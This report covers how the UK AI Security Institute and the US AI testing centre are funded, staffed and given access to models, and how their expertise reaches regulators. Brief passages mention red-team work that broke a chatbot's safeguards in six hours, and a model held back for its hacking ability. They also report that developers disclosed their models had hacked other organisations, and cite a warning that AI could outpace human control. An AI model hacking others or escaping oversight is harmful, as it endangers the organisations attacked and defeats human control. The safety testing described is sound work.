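# How national AI safety institutes are staffed and funded, and how their technical capacity spreads to regulators

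## What these institutes are and what it means for capacity to spread

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Within a year, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union had set up or announced bodies to do some of the same work. This report calls them all AI safety institutes, though some official names now use "security" or "standards" instead of "safety". The institutes mostly test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

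A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules on firms in a sector or on a type of product. For example, a financial regulator can fine a bank, and a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market. Most AI safety institutes have no such powers. If an institute's staff find that a model gives real help to someone planning a cyber-attack, they can tell the developer, brief ministers and perhaps publish the finding, but they cannot force the developer to act. A body with legal powers has to take up the finding, and it needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one. It therefore matters whether the institutes' technical skill reaches regulators.

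### What an evaluation takes

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), British testers had by May 2024 examined whether models could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether they could carry out sequences of actions that people might struggle to control, and how easily users could get round the models' safeguards.

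To test whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks, for example, security specialists first write tasks, such as finding a secret password on the last machine in a small network of deliberately vulnerable machines. Test software gives the model the task, lets it enter commands, logs each step and records whether it found the password. The British institute released its own test software, Inspect, as open source, so a regulator with one competent programmer can have it within hours. The testers repeat each task many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Long tasks on a large model use a lot of computing power.

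Someone then has to interpret the score, and software does not help much with that. A model may fail because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it clumsy tools and poor instructions, and it may succeed because the solution was in its training data. Someone has to read the logs to find out, and then judge what a 40 per cent success rate on artificial networks implies for a real hospital.

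A testing team therefore needs engineers who understand how models work, as well as specialists in security or biology who can write a hard task and recognise a dangerous answer. AI companies want the same people and can usually pay them more. The early British and American institutes still hired some prominent ones. Araujo and colleagues name Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, a key contributor to a safety method in which AI systems debate each other. These hires are little evidence of whom a provincial transport regulator could recruit.

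### The first institutes in 2024

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something like one. They singled out the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with common traits. All three were part of government, focused on technical work, and were responsible for the safety of advanced AI rather than for all government work on AI. None had regulatory powers. The EU AI Office fell outside the group because it enforces the EU's AI Act.

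The institutes shared a name but differed widely in ability. Only the British institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans and about a dozen staff. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development, and planned to adopt tests that institutes elsewhere had built. The American institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024/25, the British one had about £100 million over a longer period, and the Japanese one's budget was unclear.

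According to Araujo and colleagues, the institutes benefited from having no legal power because it kept them small and out of political fights, and made companies readier to work with them. They also suggest that companies opened their models partly for fear of stronger enforcement if they refused. These explanations are somewhat at odds, since the fear makes sense only if somebody in government is prepared to regulate. It is also not clear that voluntary access worked. Araujo and colleagues cite press reports, which the British institute denied, that companies had failed to give it the access it sought. They also acknowledge the case for the opposite design, in which one agency holds both the experts and the powers and can write technically sounder rules.

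The study describes institutes that were less than a year old at the time, draws largely on their own announcements, and is now out of date. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Their mandates also shifted towards national security and crime and, in the US, towards the interests of American industry.

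### The parts of technical capacity

Technical capacity is the ability to produce and judge technical evidence oneself. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a paper on institution-building that predates all the institutes, divides it into technical infrastructure (computing power, data, test facilities) and the people who can get meaningful information out of it. Stix argues for having both in-house because a government that cannot check claims about what the technology can do must rely on someone else, often a company, who then gains influence over the rules.

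For testing frontier models, the list should also include money and model access. Model access covers what a developer lets an institute test, when and on what terms, whether by voluntary agreement or under legal duty.

A well-resourced institute can still fail if it lacks adequate access to the model it is testing. Suppose a government gives a new institute $10 million, thirty good engineers and plenty of computing power, and asks whether the newest model could help someone shut down a water plant. The developer is based abroad, has no obligation to the institute and offers only its public chat service. The engineers write 200 tasks, and the model refuses 190 of them. Without a version that has the safeguards switched off, the engineers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it, so they can't answer the government's question. By then, the public has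 also been using the model for weeks.

If an institute entirely lacks one component of this capacity, such as access to models, computing power or people, the others are of little use. Access is not always the missing component. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so a poor institute studying such a model will probably run out of computing power or people first.

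Transfer is the movement of technical capacity from an institute to another public body. It can happen through secondment (temporarily posting staff to another organisation), training, shared tools, joint work or advice. These routes have very different lasting effects. A regulator may get the answer to one question from a briefing note, but after an engineer has worked there for a year, its own staff may be able to answer later questions without help. Counting workshops or memoranda does not measure either result.

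A regulator may also not need to acquire much capacity if it uses another trusted authority's assessment as evidence for its own legal decision, a practice called reliance. Its staff must still be able to check that the assessment covers the right version of the model, the right language and the right use.

### Why governments copy each other

Governments can copy each other's AI safety institutes, and an institute's skills can spread to regulators, but the first does not guarantee the second. Political scientists have mostly studied the copying, which they call diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, say that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's own. Their null hypothesis is that governments choose independently. If seven governments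 saw the same powerful chatbots in 2023 and each decided on its own to test them, that would not be diffusion, even if the resulting institutes looked alike.

Simmons and colleagues give four mechanisms by which one country's choice can affect another's. One is learning, in which policymakers change their beliefs because of evidence from elsewhere. In the version economists favour, policymakers follow Bayes' rule, under which the odds on a hypothesis after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a government gives a 30 per cent chance that an institute improves oversight, which is odds of 3 to 7. If it then hears of a success abroad that is twice as likely if institutes work than if they don't, the odds rise to 6 to 7, or about 46 per cent. If the institute abroad would have announced a success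 either way, the multiplier is one and the odds stay at 3 to 7. Simmons and colleagues warn that learning need not lead to the truth, because officials short of time tend to look at conspicuous successes and not at the full record.

Emulation looks similar to learning from the outside. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), which calls it imitation, distinguishes the two by what the copier pays attention to. Learners focus on the action and its consequences, like a child who sees someone touch a hot burner and keeps away from it, while imitators focus on the actor, like a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) expresses the same idea in terms of how appropriate a policy seems.

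Under competition, a government adopts a policy because rivals for investment or export markets have adopted it and it fears losing business. This could lead a government to create an AI testing body that reassures investors, or to require fewer tests that might annoy them. Under coercion, a stronger state, or an international body it influences, changes the incentives until a weaker state adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused. Simmons and colleagues include softer forms, in which a powerful country sets the standard that everyone else finds easiest to follow. They require a researcher who claims coercion to identify the coercer, show that it favoured the policy and trace the channel of influence. Gilardi (2016) finds scholarly consensus on learning, emulation and competition, but not on coercion.

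Shipan and Volden tried to distinguish the effects of learning, imitation, competition and coercion on the spread of antismoking rules among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They treated wide adoption across a state as an opportunity to learn, adoption by the nearest bigger city as a cue for imitation, and state law as the means of coercion. They found evidence of all four mechanisms, with the effect of imitation fading soonest. Smaller cities learned less from others, imitated more, and were more exposed to competition and to coercion by their state. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that their measures are indirect, since a neighbour's smoking ban is both a lesson and an economic threat. Findings about cities also may not apply to ministries. But the pattern is discouraging for regulators with few staff, which would be expected to copy more than others do and to understand less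 of what they copy.

Araujo and colleagues do not address why the institutes emerged. The timing suggests that learning from results had little to do with it, because the British institute was only months old when other governments followed, and nobody could yet say whether it had made anything safer. Emulation is a better explanation, and the summits that Britain began gave governments an occasion to make announcements. It is also plausible that governments were responding to a common shock. The EU had already begun designing its own arrangements in 2021.

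### Form without function

In earlier sociological work on organisations, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described in *The Iron Cage Revisited* three processes that make organisations in a field grow alike. In coercive isomorphism, an organisation responds to the demands of those it depends on; in mimetic isomorphism, it copies others because nobody is sure what works; and in normative isomorphism, members of a profession carry the same habits from one employer to the next. None of these processes requires the shared form to perform better. One would expect copying to be common in AI testing, where technical uncertainty is high.

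In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) applied the idea to poor countries and called it isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation keeps its legitimacy by copying the outward form of a successful one without doing the work. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission spent millions of dollars building a courthouse and a jail. In the first year the courthouse was used twice, the jail held a handful of inmates, and the backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In India, a national programme raised school budgets, hired teachers and improved buildings, but a preliminary survey finding in 2008 put teacher absence at 48 per cent, the same as in 1996. Mozambique's budget system scored an average of B on changes in form, such as new laws, and C on practice.

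On their account, donors make this worse through "premature load bearing". They reward a new organisation for looking capable, then give it tasks far beyond its capacity, so it fails before it has learned anything. An AI institute with six staff and a mandate to assess every frontier model would be a plausible example.

The cases are vivid, but Pritchett and colleagues picked them from countries they knew well, and the idea is easy to abuse. Any institution looks like form without function in its first year. A charge of mimicry needs evidence that the work still isn't getting done after some time, and most AI institutes have barely existed long enough to provide it. Pritchett and colleagues also accept that copying is right where a problem has a universal technical solution, such as their example of vaccines. Test software may be such a case, but judging whether a lender's chatbot treats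 farmers in one particular country fairly surely is not.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, finds that emerging economies produced more than half of the national AI strategies newly adopted in 2024. This count can't establish whether capacity has spread, because it doesn't measure how well governments carried out their strategies. The report describes implementation and regulatory capacity as the next challenge, particularly in Africa.

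### Trickle or drain

In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. The same idea can be applied to government. Stix asks how an agency's staff would know what to ask an outside panel of experts if no one on the staff had relevant expertise. The finding that smaller cities learned less from their neighbours is also consistent with the idea, though larger cities differ from smaller ones in money and many other ways besides prior knowledge. If the idea holds for regulators, those that most need an institute's help are the least able to use it.

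Two conflicting predictions about central institutes follow from this. The hopeful one is that an institute pays the fixed costs once, builds the tests, trains people and then advises every regulator that asks, so its expertise spreads. Araujo and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that institutes may lay the groundwork for other agencies to build up their own talent, but they cite no regulator where this had happened.

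The more pessimistic prediction is that institutes will take technical staff away from regulators. Suppose a country has forty people who can run a serious evaluation. If a new institute hires thirty of them by offering better pay and more interesting models, ten remain for all the regulators together. Regulators could also find it harder to use the institute's advice, because the people who left them are the ones who would have known what to do with it. Both predictions could also come true, with regulators losing staff in the early years and gaining staff later, provided that people who leave the institute go to regulators and not to AI companies. Deciding between the predictions requires data on where institute staff worked before, where they go next, and whether technical posts at regulators stay vacant.

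Five questions make it possible to compare one country with another on these points:

1. Who pays, how much, and for how long is the money certain?
2. Where do the skilled people come from, on what terms do they work, and do they stay?
3. Which models can the staff test, at what stage, and can the developer refuse?
4. What has reached other public bodies, by which route, and what can a regulator now do that it could not do before?
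5. Would the work survive a change of government, the end of a grant or the departure of a few key people?

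## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest and best-funded of the AI safety institutes. It has usually seen new models earlier than most, but it has no legal powers. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. By 2026 it had about 200 staff, and the prime minister was quoting its warnings to Parliament. It gained this size and influence by hiring quickly, paying well by civil service standards and persuading companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House showed how easily the companies' cooperation could stop.

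### The money

The £100 million that started the taskforce was for longer than a single year, so it doesn't give an annual budget.

The institute was allocated more money in the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. The science department received £2 billion to carry out the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review's research budgets cover the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. UKRI is describing research spending in general, but if the institute's money is also spread evenly over those four years, it comes to £60 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, gives an annual budget of about £66 million, which is closer to this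 estimate than to the £80 million a year that a three-year period would give.

The institute's government backing totalled £360 million, according to a May 2026 New York Times report that The Indian Express also ran, as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. This is £20 million more than the £100 million and £240 million combined, so it presumably includes another allocation.

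In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls this sum "additional" but gives no period for it, although the same announcement gives a yearly amount for research on AI and jobs. The money would roughly triple the institute's annual budget, from £60 million to £180 million, if it were all spent in one year, but would raise it by only half if spread over four.

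### Hiring around the usual rules

The civil service normally fills posts through open competition, which is slower than the hiring leading AI researchers are used to. They expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, the institute took this problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment.

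The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. Departments normally ask for approval of each senior appointment separately. For the institute, the Commission piloted "class approvals", under which it approves a type of role and sets conditions before anyone knows who will fill the posts. The institute can then appoint suitable people without asking again. The conditions included several technical and behavioural interviews and regular reports to the Commission. The Commission allowed only a few of these appointments at first and raised the limit as it grew more confident in the institute's process.

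The Civil Service Commission publishes the senior appointments that departments make in this way. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which covers April to September 2025, lists fifteen people at the institute, including the heads of testing and alignment and several research and software engineers. Civil servants at Pay Band 2 usually run a whole directorate, so the institute was giving some engineers the pay or rank of senior managers.

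All fifteen appointments were temporary, with terms of 24 months. This makes hiring easier, but the terms all end at around the same time in 2027. The institute would then have to find another legal route to keep these staff, or replace them in a market where they have become more valuable.

The Commission has since used class approvals with other organisations, which it does not name. The institute's way of hiring has therefore spread within government, but this does not show that its technical skill has spread too. A regulator that got the same exemption would still need the money to make competitive offers.

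The institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and then have two to four interviews. Non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, which generally require Commonwealth citizenship or settled status in Britain. One foreign recruit is Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. The New York Times reported that he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

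Security vetting limits this openness. The institute sets requirements for each role, and some posts need no national security vetting. But the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A Canadian biologist hired straight from a laboratory in Boston could start work on a model's knowledge of chemistry or biology, but she would probably have to wait two years before she could get clearance to see some of the intelligence that makes the results useful to the security services.

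The institute also takes people on secondment and consulting contracts, but it does not appear to have published how many. None of the fifteen senior appointments in the Commission's list was a secondment, though the competition regulator used the same kind of approval to bring in twelve lawyers from law firms for five to eight months each.

By June 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advert, *Director AISI*. A month earlier, The New York Times had reported "roughly 100 employees". The newspaper may have counted only technical staff, since the institute is unlikely to have doubled in size in a month.

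### What the institute pays

Most technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a standing invitation to researchers who work on controlling AI agents. These posts are exempt from the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists. The institute says this is because the work needs deep expertise.

Each salary has two parts, a civil service base salary and a technical allowance. Staff receive both as ordinary pay, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base.

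| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

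An engineer at the bottom of level 5 earns a salary of £105,000 a year, made up of a £61,620 base and a £43,380 allowance. The employer also contributes 28.97 per cent of the base to her pension, or £17,851, which brings the package to £122,851. The same rate applied to her full salary would give a contribution of £30,419. A promotion from level 6 to level 7 does not increase the employer's contribution, because the base stays the same.

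These salaries are high for government. The institute advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500, so a level 7 researcher could earn more than one of the two people in charge. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion article, states that private employers still pay more but gives no figure for the gap. The size of the pay cut that recruits accept is therefore hard to know. It matters to any country that hopes to copy the model, because a researcher might give up a fifth of her income for interesting public work but not two thirds.

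Pay accounts for less than half of the institute's budget. Even if all 200 staff were on level 7, salaries and pensions would cost about £33 million a year before national insurance, a little over half of £60 million, and the real figure must be well below that. The institute also pays for computing power and funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. A poorer government would therefore have to match more than the salaries to build the same institute.

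### Who leaves, and for where

The institute does not appear to have published its staff turnover rate or figures on where departing staff go. Without this evidence, one cannot tell whether it trains people for the rest of government or for AI companies.

The institute's careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving, a prominent early recruit, as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Ollie Ilott left the director's job to run AI policy in the science department, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). Ilott and Leung took their knowledge further into the centre of government, not to a regulator, but two senior people are a poor guide to what 200 staff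 will do.

The October 2026 funding package may make it harder for the institute to keep staff. Besides the institute's £120 million, the Treasury announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £70 million for a centre to look for cyber vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber defence programme. All three will probably recruit people who understand AI and either biology or security, and the institute is an obvious place to find them. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's contribution. These credits can't pay salaries, and they tie the lab's work to two suppliers.

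### A place near the prime minister

The institute has had political support from the top of government since it began. Rishi Sunak created it as prime minister, and Ilott had been deputy head of the prime minister's private office. The institute still advertises its "direct lines to No. 10" to job applicants.

For most of its life, the institute was formally a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government decided to abolish that department. A minister, Ruth Anderson, told the House of Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. By November, the institute's government page, headed AI Security Institute, listed it under the Cabinet Office. On 30 November, the institute's website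 still named the science department in the footer of the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), but the footer was probably out of date. The government announced the move in July, but the exact day it happened is unclear.

Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned at the time that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, or three generations of frontier models. So far there is little sign of the disruption he feared. In October, ministers recovered the institute's access to American models and increased its budget. But the reorganisation is only a few months old, and any harm to recruitment would take longer to appear.

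The move continued an earlier shift towards security. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the institute's change of name in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home office, the interior ministry. He named the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners, but mentioned no sector regulator. Regulators of lenders or employers are likely to ask about bias first, so the narrower remit took the institute further from many of the bodies that do have legal powers.

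Closeness to the prime minister, good researchers and access to models seem to have reinforced one another. Companies have a reason to cooperate with a body that the prime minister listens to. Access to their models also attracts researchers, and the institute's adverts promise access to several frontier models before release. Good researchers find flaws that the companies want to know about. Davies told the New York Times that developers try to fix what his team finds and report back, and his team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Such findings give ministers a reason to keep listening to the institute.

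Few government research teams can get a judgement to a head of government and into the news on the same day, as the institute did in November 2026. Appearing before a parliamentary committee, Burnham quoted a letter in which the institute's directors warned, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

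The claim that these strengths reinforce each other is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from the institute and its staff. It also implies that losing one strength could weaken the others. If companies stopped sharing models, for example, the jobs would become less attractive, the findings would get weaker, and ministers would have less reason to ask for them.

### Access by permission

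The institute relies on developers' agreement to test unreleased models. By July 2026 it had access agreements with the major developers and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the science department's annual report, DSIT (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

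Five months later the arrangement broke down. Anthropic did not give the institute the next version, Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official said this was because the companies were American and the government wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit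 a model.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had already admitted the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. This defence is reasonable if the leading models have similar abilities, because testing one then gives a fair idea of the others, but it fails if the missing model is ahead of the rest or if the question is whether that model's own safeguards work. Mythos was an important model to test because its hacking ability had worried its own developer.

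The White House reversed its position after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Asked how long the agreement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

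A 17-day interruption matters because tests before release are useful only while there is still time to change the model or prepare for it, and a developer can launch a product in less than 17 days. The episode also showed that the institute can't guarantee its access by performing well. A third party stopped the access even though the institute's staff had done nothing to lose the companies' trust.

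Voluntary access has other drawbacks. The institute can't test a model that a developer withholds, so the models it sees may not be representative of the ones that matter. It also depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, which gives it a reason to be tactful in public. There is no evidence that it has softened a finding, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it had.

### The dispute over legal powers

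Politicians and commentators have increasingly asked whether Britain should keep relying on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute can't compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. In a House of Commons debate in May 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that the institute's tests had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. In August, Narayan said the government would consider legally requiring testing before deployment if that became the best way to protect the public, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

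Between them, these critics describe two powers. Parliament could require developers to hand over models before releasing them in Britain. It could go further and let a public body delay a release or order a repair after a bad test result. The Grok case supports the power to delay or repair, because even if the institute had tested the image feature and found the problem, it could only have told the company. Mythos 5.1 supports compulsory access, because the institute never got to test it.

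The counterargument is that legal powers would deprive the institute of the access and staff that make its tests worth having. Araujo and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies were more willing to work with a body that could not punish them. A company under a legal duty might supply only what the law specified, through its lawyers and on the last permitted day. At present its engineers discuss flaws with the people who found them, and a statute could not easily require that kind of cooperation, even if it could require the company to supply a model by a certain date.

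Recruitment could suffer in a similar way. The institute attracts researchers by letting them pursue their own ideas and publish. If a test result could block a product worth billions, the company might challenge it in court, and lawyers would want to check each method and paper first. The class approvals might also be harder to justify for a permanent enforcement body, since the Commission granted them for urgent work and temporary posts. Some researchers might like the greater influence, though. Nobody has measured how staff would respond, so this part of the reply is a reasonable guess.

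The events of September weaken the claim about access, because the institute lost access even though it had avoided legal powers and stayed on good terms with the companies. If goodwill gives so little protection, the institute would lose less by giving some of it up. And if companies cooperate partly because they fear regulation, as Araujo and colleagues also suggested, they could become less helpful over time if the government permanently rules it out.

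But a British law might not have restored access either. If Parliament had required models to be tested before release in Britain, and the White House had then asked Anthropic not to share Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could have obeyed both governments by not selling the model in Britain. British companies would have gone without it, while foreign attackers might still have obtained it. The law would have worked only if the British market were valuable enough for Anthropic to press the White House for an exception. It would be more useful against a company that wanted to sell in Britain but preferred not to be tested.

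Parliament could also separate the two jobs by giving an existing regulator the power to demand access and punish refusal, while leaving the institute to run the tests and advise. Researchers would then stay out of most enforcement work, and companies could still talk to them fairly freely. The regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to understand the institute's results and defend a decision in court. Companies would still be somewhat less candid, because they would know that anything they told the institute might reach the regulator.

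The government has so far relied on persuasion. In November 2026 Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation and offered its expertise to other countries. These promises will add to the work of the same hundred or so technical staff. Two weeks before he spoke, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned against overstretching these staff, whom they call the institute's most critical asset.

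## The US centre for testing AI models

The US government's testing centre is stretched much further than the British institute. It has been given more tasks, but Congress has kept its funding at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. No statute establishes the centre, so the Trump administration has been able to rename it twice, rewrite its mandate and change whom its officials report to without asking Congress. In 2026 the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its research, the same year OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations.

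### Three names

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not police companies. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

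In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the new mandate. The centre would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors, track how the US compares with its rivals, and act as the industry's main point of contact in government. He wanted it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

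Some of these jobs are hard to combine, because the staff who look for dangerous flaws in a company's model also have to defend that company's interests against foreign regulators, who might want to know about the flaws. A month later the administration gave the centre more work in its AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the US ahead in AI. The plan only says what agencies "should" do, so it doesn't bind the centre, and it provides no money.

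The centre got its third name after Donald Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By mid-October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for the whole field. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a new mandate for the centre. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page edited on 30 September 2026, describes the usual mix of research, testing, guidelines and standards under the new heading. The 2026 renaming has so far changed little besides the wording, unlike the one in 2025, which changed the centre's purpose.

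### The appropriation and the loan

Congress sets the centre's funding in the instructions that accompany NIST's budget. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, it told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" of this going through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The $10 million was a ceiling, so NIST could have given the centre less and still followed its instructions.

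A second $10 million came as a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for agencies to replace old computer systems. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so it should now have run out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds half of the loan to the appropriation and estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

Agencies also have to repay this fund. From February 2024 it required them to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has prioritised full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The terms of the centre's loan do not appear to be public, but IFP dates the loan to before the June 2025 renaming, so the centre probably owes at least half, which would be $5 million, or six months of its appropriation.

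### What Congress has done with the request

The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. Of this, $11 million was base funding and $16 million was for faster testing of frontier models, more work on Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad. It prepared the request before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability.

Congress has not yet granted the money. In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for the Commerce Department and the science agencies on a party-line vote of 32 to 28 (Picon, 2026, *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts*). The bill would cut NIST's main research account to $725 million, not counting local projects (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). A larger centre would then have to compete with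 NIST's other laboratories for less money.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on 12 November. Its Republican members' summary gives NIST $1.1 billion and lists artificial intelligence among several fields to support, but includes no separate figure for the centre. The committee's chair had not said whether it would meet to debate the bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws mostly hold spending at the previous year's level, which for the centre means $10 million a year and no loan.

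### The bills to write the centre into law

In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a legal basis. It would authorise up to $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. The bill would also give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

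Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because even with more money, the centre might be unable to hire enough people to run the tests.

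The bill's supporters have also left open where the centre should sit in government. The version from the House Science Committee (2026) calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST or make it a separate agency, and whether it needs more authority. That version does not appear to have reached a vote of the full House. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also included the centre in a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would override many state AI laws. This could win votes from members who want a single set of national rules, but it also ties an uncontroversial testing body to one of the most disputed questions in American AI policy.

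A law would mainly prevent a future commerce secretary from abolishing the centre or giving it a new purpose by press statement. An administration could still dismiss directors, and Congress could still leave the budget at $10 million. Officials could also keep the centre's findings private unless the law required it to publish them.
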